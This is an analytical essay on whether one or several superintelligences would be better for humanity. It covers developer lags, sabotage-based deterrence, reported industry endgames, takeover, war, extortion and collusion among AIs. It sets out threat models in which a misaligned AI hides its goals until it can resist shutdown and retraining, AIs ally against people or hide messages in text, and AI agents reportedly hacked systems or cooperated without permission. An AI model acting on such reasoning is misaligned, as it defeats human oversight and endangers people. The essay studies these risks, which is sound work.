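Among states, uncertainty about each other's strength may instead make war more likely. One of the main worries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is that states can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Each side may judge the balance of power differently, and both could go to war expecting to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein anticipate this objection and answer that knowing each other's strength prevents wars mainly by helping the parties agree on a bargain, whereas their model assumes that the AIs can't make bargains. So secrecy may protect a weaker AI if deals are impossible, but if deals are possible, it could prevent ones that would have kept the peace.

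Having more AIs also makes it less likely that one will rule alone. To do so, an AI has to beat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 35 percent. The results wouldn't be fully independent, because a new technique that defeats one AI may defeat the others. Each AI also has more potential attackers, which gives it another reason to defend itself.

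Starting more AI projects might make a world with several superintelligent AIs more likely, but it might also make humanity less safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that with more projects, people would find it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones.

### The gap between developers

To apply the model to the present race, one would need to know the time between one developer's system becoming able to attack and another's becoming able to attack or defend. Rankings of released models are a poor guide to this lag because a developer can keep its best system private. Rendall and colleagues also describe existing measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often off target.

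If the top position keeps passing from one developer to another, leads are probably short and no developer can be sure of being ahead. Both make several leading AIs more likely. So do models that anyone can download, because a rival with enough chips can run the best of them and need not be further behind the frontier than that model is. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* expects several AIs for three reasons: narrow leads, physical limits on adding hardware, and the possibility that extra intelligence brings less and less power.

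But even a short lead may leave enough time for an attack. A company three months behind its competitor may hardly lose a customer, but if the competitor's superintelligence can prepare an attack in days, it can attack long before the company catches up. This was the situation in the example that gave 0.92. Narrow leads favour several poles only if attacks take longer than the leads last. Developers with equal models may also have unequal power, since one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies.

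There is some evidence that no developer has a monopoly on the ability to attack. 龙 writes in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all broken into or damaged the systems of other companies or of their own developers. These incidents don't show how many weeks or months separate the four companies, and a system that can break into a software company may be far from able to disable a rival superintelligence. Still, they make it harder to believe that when the first AI becomes able to attack, its rivals will have no comparable skills.

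Automated research could widen the gap between developers. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents are already so important to AI engineering that the first stages of self-reinforcing progress may have begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A developer that got there six months before its nearest rival would make five years of progress, at the earlier pace, before that rival began to speed up.

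The rival would still be only six months behind in calendar time, as in Bostrom's example. Whether automation widens the gap further depends on who can use it. If all the leading developers get good research agents at about the same time, they all speed up together. But a developer that keeps its best agents for its own use could extend its lead with each generation of models. Early gains from coding agents are consistent with both possibilities.

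Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also report sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Those delays would apply to weapons as well as consumer goods, so they would lengthen attack times. An attack made entirely of software would avoid most of them.

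### Altman's three endings

In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three ways the race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. It reported that he had told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Other outlets repeated the report, so they don't independently confirm it. One account dates the report to 19 October and attributes the details to two people familiar with Altman's remarks.

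The first ending is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news outlet, it would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world uses. Altman reportedly favours this ending. He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main laboratories would merge or pool their results in an organisation like CERN, the European particle physics centre. The new organisation would supply new models to the participating countries.

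The third is the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first developer to build an AI that can improve itself becomes enormously rich and uses its wealth to cut every competitor off from computing power, or, as Altman puts it, to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible", and he said he had included it for completeness. In July, according to Infobae, he had warned that one company, person or model with more power than the rest of the world combined would be a disaster in the long run, even if it brought some safety at first.

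None of the three endings is a lasting balance among rival superintelligences. The third has one center of power, and the second would too if every major developer joined. In the first, an agency that can only inspect would leave several powers in place, but one that can forbid any system and ration the world's chips comes close to Bostrom's singleton, with a human institution at the top. This suggests that people inside the industry look for safety in some kind of central authority more than in rivalry. It doesn't show what Altman thinks will happen, because he was describing proposals for safety.

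The first two endings would need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, but Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. He also said the company would decide within a year which ending to promote. A firm that wants a central authority but won't slow down until one exists is still racing, and if its competitors think the same way, the third ending could come about without anyone choosing it.

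### Deterrence by sabotage

States might prevent any one developer from pulling far ahead of the rest by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the major powers. A rival that builds a superintelligence will either lose control of it, which puts everyone in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

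Rivals could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model. Open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply would come next, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Defending against all of this would be very hard. No datacentre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still use hackers and insiders or sabotage the site during construction. A single rival that finds the risk unacceptable can stop a project.

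Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain the arrangement. They want states to spell out in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to build datacentres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify the datacentres. The last proposal copies the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also suggest inspections, so that a state doesn't attack a datacentre that is only running a chatbot.

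*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability depend on each side being able to see what the other is building and to disrupt it. The essay is fairly hopeful that states could improve both abilities. The precedents it lists include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea got its weapons anyway, so a state that can disrupt a project may still be unable to stop it.

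The threats might also become less believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which the authors call dangerously unstable. A state can carry out a cyberattack secretly and deny it, but it can't deny a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory. It might also hesitate to launch one over a datacentre whose purpose it isn't sure of.

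If deterrence by sabotage works, it prevents the first superintelligence rather than producing several. In the lag-attack-defence model, each AI completes its takeoff undisturbed, whereas here states interrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence would probably postpone superintelligence, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections and then proceed more carefully. The standoff could lead to a multipolar world if several states moved forward together under inspection, or to a unipolar one if a secret project escaped notice.

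Once several superintelligences exist, a similar threat might help keep the peace among them if each still depends on machines that the others can find and damage. An AI spread across thousands of hidden sites would be much harder to deter. If all of them were spread out this way, they would also be harder to conquer.

### Treaties, conquest and merger

A treaty could replace the threat of sabotage, but only if the parties could check that everyone was obeying it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt to dangerous AI would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. AI might help with verification. An AI inspector could read a project's code on site and reveal only whether the project was keeping to the rules, whereas a human inspector couldn't promise to forget what else they saw. Rendall and colleagues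 add that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments that they can't make today.

Without a reliable treaty, a balance of power can end in conquest even if everyone survives the first round. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model only one round, in which a completed defence protects against attacks from every side. But real defences go out of date, so an AI whose rival keeps growing faster would have to keep rebuilding its own, and might decide to fight while it could still win.

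States could face similar pressure. A superintelligence might help one of them remove the threat of nuclear retaliation by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile shield with no gaps. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead. But they still warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. There are precedents for considering an early attack on a rising rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened,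 but those rivals were expected to become equals rather than to rule the world.

War is wasteful, so rivals have an incentive to settle. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the stronger AI would have a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining 80. The stronger AI can expect 56 from a war and the weaker one 24, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger AI between 56 and 76. Such a range exists whenever fighting destroys something, the two sides agree on the odds, and they can divide what they are fighting over.

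The settlement would be hard to sustain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to face both of the problems that Fearon uses to explain why rational parties fight instead of settling. The parties may have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. If the laggard gives up resources in return for peace, the leader becomes stronger and has even more reason to attack later. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that the leader might keep an agreement if trade with the laggard were valuable enough.

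If two AIs merged, neither would need to trust the other's future behaviour. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. In such a merger, the two AIs write the terms of their settlement into the successor's goals and hand over power at the same moment. Neither can break the deal afterwards, because neither is still in power.

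Two human states can sign a union, but their officials and citizens keep their old loyalties. Two AIs might avoid this by replacing themselves with a single successor built to pursue agreed goals, though each would still have to check that the successor really had those goals and that the other hadn't kept a copy of itself. The ability to inspect each other and commit to agreements would also help several AIs keep the peace without merging. They might then prefer to stay separate if each cared about running its own affairs, or to merge if each cared only about results and wanted to free the resources used to guard against the others.

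Even after a merger, such a world belongs in the grid's multipolar column, because the successor would divide resources according to the bargaining power of the AIs that designed it. People would have little bargaining power by then, and would get a share only if at least one of those AIs wanted them to have it and was willing to give up something else for it.

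## The worst outcomes

In the bottom row of the grid, people die out or survive with nothing to protect them. A single superintelligence could cause this by pursuing its own goals or by obeying a small group that wants to rule permanently. Several superintelligences could cause it by going to war, by using people as hostages, or by competing so hard that none could spare the resources to look after people.

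### A misaligned ruler

The bleakest well-known account of misaligned AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, quotes an earlier post in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". In the book's argument, as summarised by the LessWrong post *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, developers who only want to make money by automating work build a dangerous system by accident, because they can't tell when they are close to one. By the time the system shows how dangerous it is, nobody can stop it. It then kills people without ill will, or gradually makes the Earth unliveable while pursuing its own goals, much as people wipe out wolves by building suburbs over their habitat.

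For a takeover like this, the system must have a goal that leaves out human interests. It must also recognize that people could interfere by switching it off, retraining it or building a competitor. It has to hide its intentions until it can resist correction, and it needs enough machines to manage without human workers. An AI that killed everyone while people still ran its power stations and repaired its hardware would soon stop working, so even a hostile AI has a reason to keep people alive until machines can do this work.

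The last step fits Wu's worst case, which unfolds in stages. The ruling AI enslaves people while they are useful. Once it no longer needs them, it ignores them, even if famine or disease wipes them out. It destroys anyone who gets in its way, possibly including people trying to rebuild human civilisation. The slavery might be short, because a system able to take over the world could probably design machines that work better than captives.

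AI Impacts, a research group, thinks each premise of the takeover argument has a substantial probability but isn't clearly true. It adds that the argument depends on how far the AI's goals are from ours, how much more capable it is, and how easily it can cause destruction. The AI should also be compared with people using the best technology of the day rather than with unaided people, which makes the gap in ability smaller.

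Others doubt that a powerful AI would attack at all. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over each other often reach outcomes other than subjugation or extermination. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant notes that many social scientists think war usually leaves the parties worse off than compromise would.

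Both points assume that the weaker side can do some damage. Suppose people and a superintelligence are dividing resources worth 100, a war would destroy 1, and the AI has a 99.9 percent chance of winning. The AI can expect about 98.9 from fighting, so people could get at most about 1.1 in a settlement. That could still be a good outcome for people, since one percent of the solar system's resources is far more than they use today. But the AI would have to keep its side of the deal for as long as people existed, and people would have no way to force it to.

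A misaligned AI is more likely to create a future worse than extinction if its goal involves people but reflects a mistaken idea of what is good for them. An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to keep them alive in misery, but one built to keep as many people alive as possible might lock billions of them in tiny cells, in pain, for as long as it could. Partial success at alignment could therefore make the worst possible outcome worse, even while improving the average outcome.

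### Permanent rule by a few

An obedient superintelligence would carry out its owner's orders against everyone else, even though it wouldn't take over for its own ends. Until now, even dictators have needed many people to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some hold over it even if they have no vote.

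If one person controlled the only superintelligence, they could replace soldiers and police with machines, so no unit could join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. They could also automate the work that pays for the state, so strikes would not reduce its revenue. AI could read everyone's messages and identify opponents before they organised. Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces could make a successful revolt impossible.

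Dictatorships also end because dictators die and their heirs quarrel. A ruler with a superintelligence might live much longer, or order it to enforce the same rules after their death.

Such a regime wouldn't have to be miserable. Many dictators mostly want obedience, comfort and praise, and one with a superintelligence could give everyone a pleasant life while giving up almost nothing. That future would belong in the middle row. The bottom row includes rulers who let everyone outside their circle starve, since they no longer need anyone's labour, and rulers who enjoy cruelty or want revenge. People who depend on one another usually have to behave tolerably, but this ruler would depend on nobody. A human tyrant is also more likely than an indifferent machine to want particular people to suffer, and advanced medicine might prevent the victims from escaping by dying.

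Having several superintelligences wouldn't rule out permanent tyranny. Five governments could each use an obedient AI to make their rule permanent, and the people under each would be equally unable to revolt. But some might flee or get help from a rival power, which Bostrom thought would be impossible under a bad singleton.

### War between AIs

In the long, indecisive conflict that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about, each AI would have reason to attack its rivals' power supplies, datacentres and factories, and people rely on many of the same things. An AI with its machines underground or in space could also use weapons that poison farmland or spread disease with less risk to itself than human commanders have usually faced, because it doesn't eat or fall ill.

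War could also start by mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) imagines two countries that each use AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, each system automatically retaliates with everything it has when it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the faulty system gives them false information, so everyone still dies. Critch accepts that better detection would help, but he also blames the practice of deterring huge threats with huge threats.

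He thinks a fast war may be more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, because a slow war gives peacemakers time to step in. But a slow war could also kill everyone. Each side might reluctantly build more and more robots to target the other's citizens and leaders until nobody was left.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating retaliation, and think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They worry that an AI short of superintelligence could miss things people grasp intuitively, or that an enemy could trick it. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it could still misjudge its chances in a confrontation if it didn't know that a rival had already broken into its systems.

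Governments might also start a war during the race to build the first superintelligence, but that could happen whether the race leads to one superintelligence or several. Only wars that begin after several superintelligences exist are a disadvantage specific to the multipolar world.

### Threats against people

If one superintelligence cares about people and another doesn't, the second can gain by threatening to hurt them. Suppose a hostile AI demands resources from an aligned one. Let *c* be what giving in would cost, *h* the harm the hostile AI threatens, and *p* the chance that it would carry out the threat if refused. If the aligned AI looks only at this one decision, it gives in when

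*p* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose giving in would lower the score of the future by 10 points. If the aligned AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is real, the hostile AI has to threaten more than 50 points of harm. A threat to kill everyone might be enough. But if the aligned AI thinks the chance is only 1 percent, the hostile AI has to threaten more than 1,000 points of harm. Extinction can't lower the score by more than 100 points, so the hostile AI would have to threaten something far worse.

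Once the aligned AI has refused, carrying out the threat uses up resources and gains nothing, so the hostile AI would do better to bluff. But a known bluffer gets no concessions, so the hostile AI might make itself unable to back down, perhaps by building a separate machine to carry out the threat. If AIs can inspect one another's code, they can check that such a commitment is real. The aligned AI may also have committed itself never to give in. If each made its commitment before learning of the other's, the threat would be carried out even though neither wanted that.

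A reputation for never giving in should discourage threats, since nobody gains by threatening an AI that won't comply. It works only if the other AIs know about it in time and believe it, and even then one of them might test it. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would reliably avoid such disasters. They might be very good at it, because carrying out a threat is wasteful for both sides.

This danger arises only if some of the AIs care about people and others don't. If none cared, threatening to hurt people would be useless, and if all did, none would be willing to hurt them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find such a mixture reassuring in their example where a tenth of the AIs are aligned, because that tenth would advocate for humanity. But the presence of AIs that care about people would also give the others a reason to take people hostage.

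A single superintelligence would have no rival to extort. Once nobody could revolt, a dictator would have little reason to torture some people to frighten the rest into obedience.

### Displacement by competition

People could also lose everything without any AI attacking or threatening them. In a story Critch calls the Production Web, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies that human auditors can't follow. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that regulators struggle to show any harm to consumers.

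Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten humanity. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. In the second retelling, countries with looser rules boom while stricter ones relax their rules or become less important. All three versions end the same way. Correcting one AI or closing one company wouldn't save anyone, because competitors would take over its role.

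Humanity can die out even if the AIs are at peace with each other. In the fastest version of this outcome, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting.

Competition can work against an AI that looks after people. In an invented example, two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a little on people and grows by 9 percent. After a hundred years, the second AI has about 29 percent of their combined resources, and after five hundred, about 1 percent.

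Yet by the hundredth year the second AI is also more than 5,000 times richer than when it started, so the people it supports could be living very well. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss of influence relative disempowerment, which can happen even while people get richer. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment once growth reached physical limits and the faster-growing AI competed with people for land and energy.

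Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture and government, since AI could also replace people as makers of culture and as officials. Losing their role in one area could make it harder for people to keep their role in the others. For example, someone without an income has less influence over politicians, and politicians who don't need workers have less reason to protect incomes. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* argues that this process could end in extinction even if developers prevent AIs from scheming against people.

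*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. In its economic scenario, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies had built the systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

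One objection is that automated companies still have owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated as its competitors, win the same contracts and pay its profits to people. Automation alone therefore doesn't explain why the money would go anywhere else, which suggests that Critch's story depends on the companies being misaligned, as he assumes. But the profits would reach only people who own shares, and only while somebody enforces their property rights. The state may become less willing to enforce those rights if it no longer needs citizens.

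Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He examines the version by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to build up until society collapses. In both, he argues, each harm makes others worse and nothing counteracts them. He thinks people would organise against the changes, and that expectations alone could change what happens. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may act long before it does.

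Jedlička is right that the slide isn't inevitable, and resistance would be most effective early, while people can still strike, vote and refuse orders. But resistance also has to overcome competition between countries, because a country that resisted alone might become weaker than those that didn't. In Critch's version with the banks, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find they can't without a civil war. Jedlička expects that major social conflict may accompany the spread of AI, so resistance could prevent displacement and still be very destructive.

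A single aligned superintelligence, or any other singleton of the kind Bostrom had in mind, could easily stop the competition. His chapter on multipolar outcomes describes an extreme case of how competition might end without one, in a society full of astonishing technology with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

### Would rivals prevent an extermination?

Wu argues that people are much less likely to be wiped out if there are several superintelligences. A single ruling AI can exterminate people at any time, but rivals may block one another. One AI might intervene if it calculated that killing everyone would help its rivals more than itself. AIs may also be too busy with each other to attack people. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits, and suggests that people could use the time to recover and secretly build up their strength.

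This argument is about how likely the worst outcome is. If everyone dies, the outcome is equally bad with one AI or several. The argument could still be a good reason to prefer several AIs, if it is sound.

Having more AIs also means having more that might want to kill everyone. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of wanting to, and would certainly succeed if it ruled alone. A single AI then creates a 10 percent risk of extinction. With ten AIs whose goals are independent, the chance that at least one wants to kill everyone is about 65 percent. If each AI that wants to tries once, the others must stop about nine in ten attempts to keep the risk of extinction at 10 percent. If they stop 99 in 100, the risk falls to about 1 percent, but if they stop only half, it rises to about 40 percent.

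Wu's claim therefore requires the other AIs to block extermination attempts very reliably. That is plausible if extermination takes a long campaign with armies of robots, which the other AIs would notice and might see as a threat to themselves. It is much less plausible if one AI can secretly release an engineered disease, because the others would have to detect it almost immediately and care enough to produce a cure.

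The AIs' goals may not be independent either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many agents are alike, one unusual input can make them all fail at once. If ten AIs all have the same flaw, either all of them want to exterminate people or none do, and if all do, no AI will oppose it. The risk is then 10 percent, the same as with one AI.

The motive Wu describes could also lead an AI to harm people. An AI that fears that a rival will seize the land and energy people use might block the rival, but it might instead take those resources first. It has a stronger reason to protect people if their presence makes a useful buffer or they have something to trade.

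The proverb fits the situation poorly. The fisherman can pick up both animals because he is stronger than either, while people would be much weaker than every AI. They would have to build up their strength without any of the AIs noticing, and any AI that did notice might treat them as a new rival. Rivalry between the AIs might give people more time, which is useful if some of the AIs are friendly, but it doesn't give people the power to use that time.

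### Alliances against people

Wu's argument also fails if the rivals cooperate. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that they would, even if they disliked each other more than they disliked people. The essay mentions some exotic ways superintelligences might coordinate, such as reasoning so similarly that each could predict the others' choices, or hiding messages in ordinary text. But Ruthenis thinks it is enough that the powerful can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the weak.

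In the essay's main example, two industrial nations that hate each other both want a small tribe's territory. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. The offer is reasonable, and the nation considers it, but it meets its enemy many times between its meetings with the tribe. It uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, the enemy learns of the scheme and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory between them.

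Suppose, for example, that two AIs hold resources worth 45 each and people hold 10. If one AI joined with people to attack the other, they might have a 55 percent chance of winning, in a war that destroyed 20. On average, they would end up with 44 between them, less than the 55 they started with. If the two AIs attacked people instead, they might have a 99 percent chance of winning while destroying only 1. On average, they would end up with about 98 between them, up from 90. These numbers are invented, but fighting an equal will usually be much riskier and more destructive than robbing someone weak.

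One commenter on the essay pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly, with native peoples taking sides, and that the choice of ally seemed to matter. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for it. The commenter claimed only that outcomes varied a great deal, not that the colonised had generally benefited. The history suggests that rivals can take nearly everything from the people caught between them without uniting. Colonists also needed local guides, trade and soldiers, but superintelligences might need no such help.

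The same commenter made a stronger argument: AIs that are partly aligned with people would naturally form a coalition around that shared concern, and the others would form a weaker one out of necessity. The commenter compared the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. But the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, so that war is also an example of powers with very different values working together against a common enemy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could influence such a coalition as small states influence international politics. Small states can usually offer something, such as territory for a base or a vote in an international body. Unless some of the AIs valued people for their own sake, people would need to have something that the AIs couldn't easily do without and couldn't easily take.

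Another commenter thought engineers could prevent conspiracies by giving AIs no memory between tasks. A system might check a hospital patient's treatment, forget it, and then check the design of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This could make today's systems much safer, but it offers little protection once superintelligences hold power, because they could keep whatever memories they liked.

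In July 2026, many AI agents from OpenAI cooperated without permission during a test. This is weak evidence about whether AIs from different developers would cooperate, since agents from one developer usually run the same model or closely related ones and may have the same goal. As Gradient Institute notes, agents with a shared flaw can all make the same mistake and appear to have agreed independently. The incident would be more relevant if different companies' AIs were very similar, as they might be if the companies used much the same training data and methods.

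Whether rival AIs would ally against people depends mainly on whether any of them cares about people. If none does, they look more likely to cooperate against people than to protect them, because people have little to offer and the AIs can divide what they take. If even one powerful AI does care, the others have to consider what they would lose by fighting it. They might therefore leave people alone, or they might threaten people to get something from that AI.

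### Which world has the worse extreme

The table compares the worst possible outcomes in each world for the five parts of human welfare. One outcome counts as worse than another if it would leave people worse off, however unlikely it is.

| Part of welfare | Worst with one superintelligence | Worst with several | Worse extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | Neither |
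| How well people live | A cruel ruler or a badly specified goal keeps people in agony | An AI keeps people in agony to carry out a threat | Neither |
| Freedom and self-government | One permanent ruler, with nowhere to flee | Several permanent rulers, or an economy that people can't influence | Unipolar |
| How widely benefits are spread | One person has everything | A few owners have everything | Unipolar, slightly |
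| Long-run potential | People lose all of it | People lose all of it | Neither |

The second row is a tie because a single ruler with control of everything could inflict any suffering that several AIs could. A single ruler would do so only if it were cruel or had a badly distorted goal. With several AIs, one might create suffering to win a concession, even if it had no interest in suffering for its own sake. That additional motive could make the multipolar world worse if "worst" means the average of the bad futures rather than the single worst one.

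Freedom is the clearest argument against a single ruler, because even harsh rival states could leave people somewhere to escape to. But this advantage might not help them much. They would still have nowhere to go if the rivals returned refugees to one another, or if none of the rivals needed humans any longer.

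## The best outcomes

In the top row of the grid, people are safe and free, and they have far more of what they need than anyone has today. Wu imagines AIs that look after people like "very kind gods". Technology flourishes, and nobody has to work to survive. Wu thinks this future would be nearly the same with one superintelligence or several, which seems right for daily life. A family with an excellent doctor, good schools and cheap power might never notice whether one AI or several provided them. The two worlds differ more in what it takes to keep things that way, and in what happens when a well-meaning AI makes a mistake.

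### The advantages of a single decision

A single ruler has no rivals to guard against. Bostrom points out that arms races use up resources even if they never lead to war. If ten powers each spent 20 percent of their resources on defending themselves against the other nine, a fifth of the world's resources would do nothing for people. A friendly superintelligence ruling alone could spend nearly all of that fifth on helping them. Ten friendly superintelligences might trust one another enough to disarm, but each would first have to be sure that the others were friendly and would stay that way. Two friendly AIs can also disagree about what people need.

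A single ruler could also pay for things that help everyone. Suppose a defence against asteroids costs 5 and is worth 1 to each of ten powers. A power that built it alone would spend 5 to get 1, so each would rather let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. A ruler that cared about everyone would build it, because the total benefit of 10 exceeds the cost of 5. Ten powers could also agree to share the cost, and superintelligent negotiators might find this easy. Agreement gets harder with thousands of powers, because each can expect the project to go ahead without its contribution.

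Everyone's safety from some dangers depends on the least careful power. If nine powers check every order for synthetic DNA and the tenth doesn't, someone can still obtain a lethal virus from the tenth and release it anywhere. A single authority could apply the same rule everywhere. It could also tax growth or limit the copying of AIs, so that AIs that spent money on people no longer fell behind those that didn't.

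The biggest advantage of a single ruler may be having time to decide. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for putting off choices that later generations couldn't undo, such as who owns the resources of space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a power that claimed a large part of it could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. Several powers would therefore each have a reason to expand before deciding what the resources were for. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent this wasteful scramble. A single ruler could wait a few centuries before using the stars, while people thought about what to do with them, and that would be a short delay in a future that might last millions of years.

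MacAskill also wants new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Several superintelligences could make temporary agreements too, but each would have to trust the others not to seize an advantage in the meantime. MacAskill thinks rival states might manage something like this, because few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, and neither side would gain much by cheating if each could quickly see the other speeding up.

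Time helps only if the ruler wants to learn. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are mistaken. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser could do the same.

Bostrom thinks a good single ruler, or singleton, might deliberately keep a range of different societies so that they didn't all fail in the same way. The people living under it, or their elected representatives, could set its goals. It could also avoid the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement, though he accepts that some singletons would waste a good deal on extra layers of administration.

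### Separate powers and room for experiment

With several powers, societies could live differently without needing one ruler's permission. One society might give every child an AI tutor while another kept human teachers, and after thirty years parents in both could compare the results. People who disliked life in one society could move to another, if the powers kept their borders open. A single ruler could run the same trial, but it would choose which societies took part and could stop the trial early in any of them.

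A commenter on *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* thinks competition among societies has apparently also helped people improve their moral views, but doubts that this will last. AI-optimised persuasion might replace human debate and break whatever process led to past progress, even if power stayed spread out. A wise single ruler could instead use AI to build a better process on purpose. Both claims are speculative, and the second also requires a ruler who worries about being morally wrong, which a struggle for power might not select for.

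The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, argues for decentralised futures in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. Several of its proposals would make it easier for people to cooperate without a central authority. For example, everyone might have a personal AI that looks for useful deals, negotiates the terms and makes sure the other side keeps its promises. If these AIs could read each other's code, each could check what the other would do before committing. Strangers could then make agreements that today would require a court to enforce.

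The institute also admires the design of seL4, a small program at the core of some operating systems. seL4 gives each part of a computer system access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Autonomous machines protected by seL4 withstood a challenge set by DARPA, the American military's research agency. If engineers built a society of AIs on the same principle, it could survive the failure of any one AI.

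But seL4 works because the core controls every other part and no part can overrule it. That makes it a better model for a singleton that enforces a few basic limits than for a balance among equals. Several superintelligences would have to enforce the limits on one another, and the personal AIs in the institute's other proposal might be far too weak to help.

### Paretotopia

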